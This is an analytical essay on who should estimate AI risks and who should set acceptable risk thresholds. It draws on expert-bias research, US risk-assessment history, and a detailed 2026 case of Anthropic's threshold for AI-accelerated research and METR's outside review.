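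The test case was a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had argued in public hearings that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who thought the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had been involved in the dispute since 1974 but had had almost no direct contact.

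Marino and Becker's first list claimed that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to do so, and that no such effect can be shown to be harmless. The other experts replied that these claims were too vague to test. Refuting the first would require proving that the fields could not cause any effect at all. The third was worded as a statement about biology, but it put the burden of proof on the power companies.

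The revised list was much better. Its claim was that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behavior, and it included measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups. Two of the four opposing experts found the list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested further improvements, including a complete list of measures, so that nobody could add new ones whenever the old ones showed no difference. The fourth did not comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, which that expert denied.

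The separation largely worked, although only one side wrote a list and both of Mazur's co-authors came from that side. The experts who defended the lines then refused to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, or that an untried procedure might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences.

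Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals. Opponents of the transmission lines also objected to the companies' power to force farmers to sell land, and to the nuclear plants that the lines might encourage. Fischhoff, in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, observes that few risk controversies concern only the size of the risk, which can be a side issue in a dispute about who benefits or who holds power. Mazur still thought a factual ruling worthwhile because it could help people who had not taken a side. The more practical lesson for a regulator is that experts may refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it. An AI company that already has permission to release its models has little reason to volunteer for a hearing on whether they are dangerous, so the regulator may have to make participation a condition of release.

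### Whether experts' judgments follow their values

Mazur's experts disagreed in public and had obvious sides, but experts on a panel may be influenced by their values without knowing it. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reviews experiments on this.

In one of the first trials, in 1977, Mahoney sent specialists in behavior modification a research paper on a question that mattered to their field. Every copy described the same methods, but the results differed. The specialists rated the methods more highly, and were more likely to recommend publication, when the results supported their own views. Those who disliked the results were also significantly more likely to notice an accidental typing error that bore on the research.

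Lord and colleagues (1979) gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better, whichever method that study used. After reading both studies, the two groups disagreed more than before. Koehler later found the same kind of bias in an experiment with professionals on both sides of the debate over extrasensory perception, so expertise does not reliably prevent it.

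Plous applied the idea to technological accidents that fall short of catastrophe. After such an accident, supporters of the technology feel safer because the safeguards held, while opponents feel less safe because the accident happened. An AI panel that reviews a contained incident may divide in the same way. Asking its members beforehand what sort of incident would raise or lower their estimates would make it harder for them to divide like this.

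Surveys have examined professional risk judgments more directly than these experiments did. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked members of the US Society of Toxicology and members of the public about basic assumptions in judging chemical risks. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over how well animal studies predict effects on people. The evidence didn't settle that question, so their values could influence their answers.

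Heeren and colleagues (2017) studied researchers' views on whether grizzly bears around Yellowstone should keep their protection under the US Endangered Species Act. The most influential factors in the researchers' recommendations were their values about human use of wildlife and what they expected their peers to recommend. Researchers who saw greater threats to the bears were more likely to recommend protection, but that relationship disappeared once the analysis included those two factors.

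This result doesn't show that the researchers' estimates of the threats were biased. Whether a species deserves legal protection depends partly on how much risk of extinction is acceptable, so one would expect values to affect the answer. The law requires a decision based on the best available science, but science alone could not settle the question the researchers were answering. Similarly, a panel asked whether a model is "safe to release" will probably reveal its members' values even if every member is honest. The toxicologists' answers are more worrying for anyone who relies on estimates, because they concerned how dangerous chemicals are, not what to do about them.

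An employer's influence can also be smaller than people assume. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists funded by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. He points out that a gap between two groups shows at most that someone is biased, without showing who, and both groups may be wrong. Industry toxicologists might see less danger in chemicals because their employers influence them, because people who trust chemicals take jobs in industry, or because they know more about how factories handle them.

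### The evidence on AI experts

There is little comparable evidence on AI. The closest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a median estimate of 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

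The participants discussed the question at length and looked for *cruxes*, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither the skeptics nor the concerned group moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

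Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and what kind it would be. That looks more like a disagreement about facts than about risk tolerance, but the study could not rule out an influence from values. It recruited people because they disagreed, and the groups differed in profession as well as opinion. It also did not test whether participants' views followed their employers, or measure how much risk they would accept.

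The virologists who greatly overestimated novices' success in the laboratory trial on virus reconstruction may not have had a political motive, since people commonly overestimate how easily novices can learn their trade. Testing whether company staff make lower estimates of AI risk than outsiders because of where they work would require giving both groups the same questions and evidence, and preferably following some of the staff after they changed jobs. Until someone does this, regulators would be safer assuming that the problem found among toxicologists could also occur in AI.

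### Five checks for leakage

A regulator can check whether panel members' tolerance for risk has influenced their estimate, and whether the board has changed its own tolerance to fit that estimate. The table lists five checks, each with a sign to look for and an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Check | Sign of a leak | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the tolerance before anyone sees the estimates | The board changes its limit afterward, by about enough to change the decision | The estimate showed the board a consequence it had overlooked |
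| Hide the trigger from the estimators | Experts who know the trigger give different estimates from those who don't | Chance, if the groups are small |
| Compare estimates across affiliations | Company staff consistently estimate less risk than outsiders with the same evidence | The staff understand the evidence better |
| Change the stated tolerance and ask again | Estimates move when only the limit has changed | Experts took the limit as a hint about the facts |
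| Look at how past results are distributed | Many fall just below the limit and few just above | Companies added safeguards until they met it |

The first check requires little more than a dated document. If later changes must apply to every company, a board that loosens the limit to approve one company's product also loosens it for that company's competitors.

Small panels make the second check much weaker. The forecasts in Parry and colleagues' first survey had a 200-fold spread. If a regulator had told a random half of the 77 forecasters the trigger, and the forecasts followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two halves would have had to differ by a factor of about six before the regulator could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A leak that doubled or halved the estimates would have gone unnoticed. The check works better on narrow questions, such as the chance that an attacker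 gets past a company's antivirus software, because experts disagree less about them.

Comparing affiliations has the weakness that MacCoun describes, so a regulator that finds a gap between the two groups should look into its cause. The regulator can have the groups exchange evidence and answer again. If the gap closes, it probably came from a difference in knowledge. If it stays, the regulator can compare both groups' records on questions that now have answers, such as how well an earlier model performed in a trial, to see whether the company's staff tend to err in their employer's favor. Comparing affiliations will also miss values that everyone on the panel shares. Mazur was content to leave shared values alone because the contending interest groups had all agreed to them. But if every panelist comes from a few AI companies and their funders, agreement within the panel is weak evidence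 that the public shares its values.

### Testing whether the limit moves the estimate

The fourth check is an experiment that tests whether experts' estimates depend on the limit. The limit should have no bearing on how likely an epidemic is, so an expert whose estimate changes with it is using information that ought to be irrelevant. MacCoun lists this as one of the standard ways to demonstrate bias, and it works even when nobody knows the true answer.

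One of Hammond's early studies suggests a method. Ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their answers to an inkblot test. Hammond used half the cases to work out how much weight each clinician gave to different features of the answers, then used those weights to predict the clinician's judgments on the other half. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a fairly simple formula closely matched the clinicians' judgments. The weights also showed that some clinicians relied on features unrelated to intelligence.

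A regulator could write 40 short descriptions of imaginary models, varying the test scores, the safeguards and the stated limit independently. Each panelist would estimate the risk in every case. Analysts could then calculate how much each feature affected that panelist's answers, and the limit should have almost no effect. Because every panelist answers many times, this method can detect whether the limit influences a single person's estimates, which a comparison between two halves of a panel cannot. But imaginary cases have no consequences, so a panelist who would shade a real estimate may answer these honestly.

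The direction of the shift does not reveal the motive. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 0.3%. If they want the model released, a limit of 0.1% gives them a reason to report slightly less than 0.1%, while a limit of 1% lets them report 0.3%. If they want the model blocked, they can report 0.3% under the first limit but need to report more than 1% under the second. In both cases, the estimate is higher when the limit is higher. The same might happen with an expert who has no preference because, as in the experiment with social security numbers, people's answers drift toward a number they have just seen. Whether estimates fall just below or just above the limit is better evidence of motive.

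### Results just below the line

Bunching just below a limit becomes visible only over many decisions. Suppose a regulator with a 1% limit finds that, of ten past assessments between 0.8% and 1.2%, nine are below the limit. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more would be below it only about 1% of the time. A single near miss, such as Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.5, is not evidence of anything, because some honest results will fall close to the limit.

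Developers test few frontier models each year, so the regulator would probably have to pool results from several companies. It would also have to distinguish real reductions in risk from cosmetic ones. A company that reduces its estimated risk from 1.3% to 0.9% by adding stronger identity checks has done what the limit was meant to achieve, unlike one that gets there by lowering seven uncertain inputs by a few percent each. The final figure is the same either way, so companies should keep every draft of an assessment, with the date and reason for each change. The regulator can then check whether a company mostly changed its safeguards or its assumptions after it first calculated a total, and whether the assumptions nearly always moved in the same direction.

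## Who should make each judgment

Separating the estimate of a risk from the decision about how much risk to tolerate works best when different people are responsible for each. US regulators have argued since the early 1980s about how separate the two groups should be. In AI, one company often does both jobs. Records of how its assessment changed are useful only if someone outside the company can demand to see them.

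### Assessment and management in US regulation

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. Critics at the time suspected US agencies of adjusting the science on chemicals to fit decisions they had already made, and Congress had asked for advice on whether a separate scientific organization should assess the risks instead. The report distinguishes *risk assessment*, which estimates the harm, from *risk management*, which weighs that estimate against costs, politics and feasibility to decide what to do.

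The committee told agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but advised against moving the assessors elsewhere, because it thought regulators needed to talk to them to interpret the estimates properly. It also accepted that assessors would face choices that science could not settle, such as how to extrapolate from animals to people. It wanted agencies to publish guidelines for those choices.

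Critics later complained that the distinction had become a wall, and that the assessors behind it were answering the wrong questions. The Council took up this complaint in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. One chapter, the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, describes cases in which careful analysis missed the point of a dispute:

- **Yucca Mountain.** The US government spent billions of dollars assessing the permanent disposal of nuclear waste at one site. Many people thought it would have been more productive to assess temporary storage while the country debated whether it wanted a permanent solution.
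- **Chester, Pennsylvania.** This city of about 40,000, most of them low-income African Americans, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator. When a company proposed a soil decontamination plant, the state offered to estimate the health risk the plant would add. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution. The regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study the city's total pollution, including how the hazards interacted.
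- **The Mediterranean fruit fly.** California's assessors studied the danger to residents of spraying malathion, on the assumption that the flies had only recently arrived and that spraying would eradicate them. Critics argued that the flies were already established, in which case the state should have compared spraying with biological control.

The choice of which harms to count can mislead in the same way. In 1987, two men in Brazil pried open a capsule of radioactive cesium. Four people died, 50 needed treatment, the clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm products fell by half. Counting only the deaths and injuries would make this sound like a local accident.

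If a regulator asks a panel only whether a model's safeguards are good enough for public release, the panel has no reason to estimate how much safer it would be to restrict the model to vetted customers. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, that restriction cuts the added cyber harm by more than 99%.

The 1996 committee proposed alternating analysis with deliberation. Officials and the people affected help frame the problem and choose which options and harms to study. Analysts then produce estimates, and the group discusses them and may give the analysts new questions to study.

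A drawback of repeated exchange is that assessors learn what everyone hopes they will find. The two reports are compatible if the exchange happens before and after the estimate but not during it. Chester's residents could ask for a study of total pollution without saying what it should conclude. After seeing the results, they could ask the analysts to add a missing harm, but not to lower a figure. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to companies and campaigners.

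### Scientific bodies that make no recommendations

The main international bodies that assess AI make factual judgments and do not set limits on risk. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research and does not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly asked its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, for reports that are relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

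The UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Within weeks, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accused the panel of playing politics and objected to its definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". That definition mentions neither humans nor objectives, whereas the OECD's 2019 definition described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio thinks policies based on the UN definition will overlook the people who build and deploy the systems.

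Whether to describe AI risk as a property of the system or as a result of companies' decisions is a value choice, and it could affect thresholds. A regulator who uses the first description will tend to ask what a model can do, while one who uses the second will also ask who gets access and on what terms.

But Salvaggio's explanation for the wording is weaker. It rests partly on Bengio's concern with existential risk, yet the same article shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition in 2023, before the UN panel existed. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the panel's report identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm. The definition may have a political effect, but it does not commit anyone to accepting more or less risk.

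The EU's AI Act brings scientists closer to the decision. A panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to investigate or restrict the model. This resembles the 1983 division of roles, although the experts still have to decide how strong their suspicion must be to justify an alert.

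### Laws that leave the likelihood open

Legislators in California and New York have defined how severe an incident must be to count as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of an incident above its cut-offs for casualties and damage. Two lawyers could agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident each year and still disagree about whether that is "material".

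The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to the companies. Signatories must describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and define tiers of risk based at least partly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly has a section on determining whether a risk is acceptable, and separate tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the framework in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

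Companies have also influenced legislators. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others have followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Starting from them was practical because the companies had already worked out what to test, but it also means that the laws give legal force to risk tolerances that companies chose for themselves.

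The White House has focused on how companies manage safety. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September.

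As announced, the standards concern how a company carries out its safety work, not how much risk it may accept. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without asking whether the rules allow too much danger. The standards could still set a tolerance indirectly. For example, a requirement that monitoring catch 99% of dangerous requests would permit whatever harm the other 1% caused.

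### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which makes the decisions. These decisions can delay the company's own work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed great progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

But the leadership also controls the assessors' jobs. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from the same month that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. The company moved the team's work into other groups, so the tests may be as good as before. But it is harder for assessors to deliver unwelcome results to people who can reorganize their department.

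At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes an exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision.

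This exception gives the choice between marginal and total risk to people less involved with the product. The trust is also fairly independent on paper. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as financially disinterested and able to elect a majority of the board, but the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

Sharma asks whether such arrangements would survive a missed revenue target, and suggests that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. A company that could not afford the delay has in effect already decided how much risk to accept. Anthropic was under considerable pressure in November because it was about to sell $56 billion to $63 billion of its own shares, based on the price range in its filing.

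### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

That filing included a decision about a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for severe risks, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research until capabilities advance faster than people can test or control them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for this risk. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, to two years' worth in one year, that the company can "observe or expect". AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

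The main events of 2026 were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up progress "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | In its first share filing, Anthropic warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterward |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes an outside assessment |
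| 9 November | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not itself appear to meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The case involves a question of fact, a standard of evidence and a choice of response.

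#### How fast progress was

METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

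Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra judged from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. If so, the company did not need to rely on expectation.

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI. If so, the faster pace of 2025 may be the right baseline, and the ratio would be lower than one based on METR's whole comparison period. Someone would have to decide which months to count before more data would help to settle this.

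METR also checked the August report against a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

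"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate but misleading, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 was tiny compared with the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR had already objected to Anthropic's evidence in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

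#### How much evidence was enough

With an estimate of about 2 and a range from 1.3 to 3, whether a company acts depends on its standard of evidence. A company that acted only when the whole range was above 2 would not have acted yet. A company that required only a 10% chance of a doubling would probably have acted months earlier, and would be treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

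Using forecasts as well as observations makes it less likely that a crossed threshold will go unnoticed. Much of the evidence is what Anthropic calls "lagging indicators", because a model's abilities can be measured only after the research behind it is finished. Since Anthropic admits that it failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time, this lag is a good reason to act on forecasts.

However, the word "expect" is too vague to serve as a standard. Neither the rule as Zinner quotes it nor the filing specifies how confident the company must be or when the doubling must happen. Without a date, a company that believed AI would eventually double the pace of research would already have met the threshold when it wrote the rule. A less cautious company could use the same vagueness to avoid the threshold, by refusing to say it expected a doubling until the data made that undeniable.

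Outsiders also have trouble checking a forecast. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reason to keep it from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

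#### What to do about it

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and do more security research and alignment tests, but it does not require the company to stop. Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications". GovAI notes that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

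Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Whether a pause by one company would reduce the total risk is partly a factual question about how quickly its rivals would catch up. But neither METR nor any other evaluator can answer the moral question of whether a company is justified in adding to a danger because others would create it anyway.

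Anthropic's chief executive has asked for the government to make part of this decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The length of that wait is a choice about how much risk to tolerate.

Anthropic's choice of unit also mattered. Its policy measures the overall pace of progress, which it distinguishes from researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that researchers would initially have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the pace, because progress also depends on computing power. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the pace by only about 20% to 40%. A threshold set at doubled productivity would therefore have applied much sooner, and no measurement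 could show which threshold is the right point to start worrying.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a recent update to it. The company also chose the standard of evidence, supplied the data, decided that it had met the threshold and is now choosing the response. METR's independent work improved the estimate but gave METR no say over the other choices.

### Information, legitimacy and exposure to the risk

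The usual argument for letting companies set thresholds is that only they can see an unreleased model and that they can act within days. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside AI labs.

This is a strong argument for involving company staff in the estimate, though they may skew it in their employer's favor. Their knowledge advantage may also shrink, since Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Knowing how dangerous a model is does not give anyone a special right to decide how much danger other people should face. Companies also know what a delay would cost, but they can tell a regulator that without making the decision themselves.

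Legislators and regulators have a better claim to set the risk tolerance because voters can remove the people responsible, and courts can review how they used their powers. Laws and regulations can also bind every company at once, which would address Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

Public authorities may adopt the industry's preferences without noticing, and the laws based on company frameworks show how easily this can happen. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture". But if a legislature copies a limit from a company, a later legislature can at least change it. The weakness of national legitimacy is harder to fix. An epidemic would not stop at the US border, so a risk tolerance set in Washington would expose billions of people who cannot vote in US elections.

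People exposed to a risk have a claim to a say in judging it, and they sometimes notice what officials miss. Chester's residents, for example, changed the question that analysts were asking. People may also object to even a small risk with real benefits when they can't choose whether to take it, as in the debate over fluoride in shared water supplies, which the National Academies also discuss. People who never use AI can't choose whether to take on the risks of a powerful model either.

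The public cannot decide on every release, and a majority may accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority, as Chester's majority did. A panel of randomly chosen citizens, given time to question experts, could advise on the risk tolerance, while a legislature would remain responsible for adopting it. Legislators who rejected the advice would have to explain why.

Laypeople's answers about how much risk to tolerate can be unstable. That is a reason to ask them carefully, but it does not show that experts' preferences should replace theirs, as some people would prefer. In the warfarin study, the doctors' preferences differed from those of the patients, who were the ones at risk. Experts can help by pointing out where someone's answers conflict and letting that person resolve the conflict.

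The 166 experts polled in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. Most of them belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts or were prominent AI researchers, so their answers don't show what the public wants. The question also treated setting a threshold as a single task. Someone who wanted companies to estimate the risk and legislatures to decide how much risk to tolerate could have given the same answer as someone who wanted everybody to negotiate over both.

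Dividing the task gives each group the part for which it has the best claim:

| Judgment | Who mostly makes it now | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms and options to study | The company | A regulator, after hearing from the people exposed |
| How large the risk is | The company, with some outside review | A technical panel with access to the company's data |
| How severe a harm must be to count | Legislatures in California and New York, companies elsewhere | A legislature |
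| How likely a severe harm may be | The company | A legislature, or a regulator acting on its instructions |
| How sure to be before acting | The company | The regulator |
| What happens at the threshold | The company | The regulator sets a minimum, and the company may do more |

The standard of evidence is the item legislators are most likely to leave to the technical panel, because it looks like a matter of statistics. Anthropic's case shows how much this standard matters. If a law set the acceptable likelihood of a catastrophe but let each company define "expect", companies would keep much of their current control.

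Until a legislature acts, companies have to set tolerances themselves, but they can still move the decision away from the people who run the product. Anthropic could extend its rule on marginal risk so that the board and the trust must also approve any change to a threshold, the standard of evidence or the planned response. It could also publish its reasons for each change, so that a future regulator can see which limits rest on evidence and which the company simply chose.
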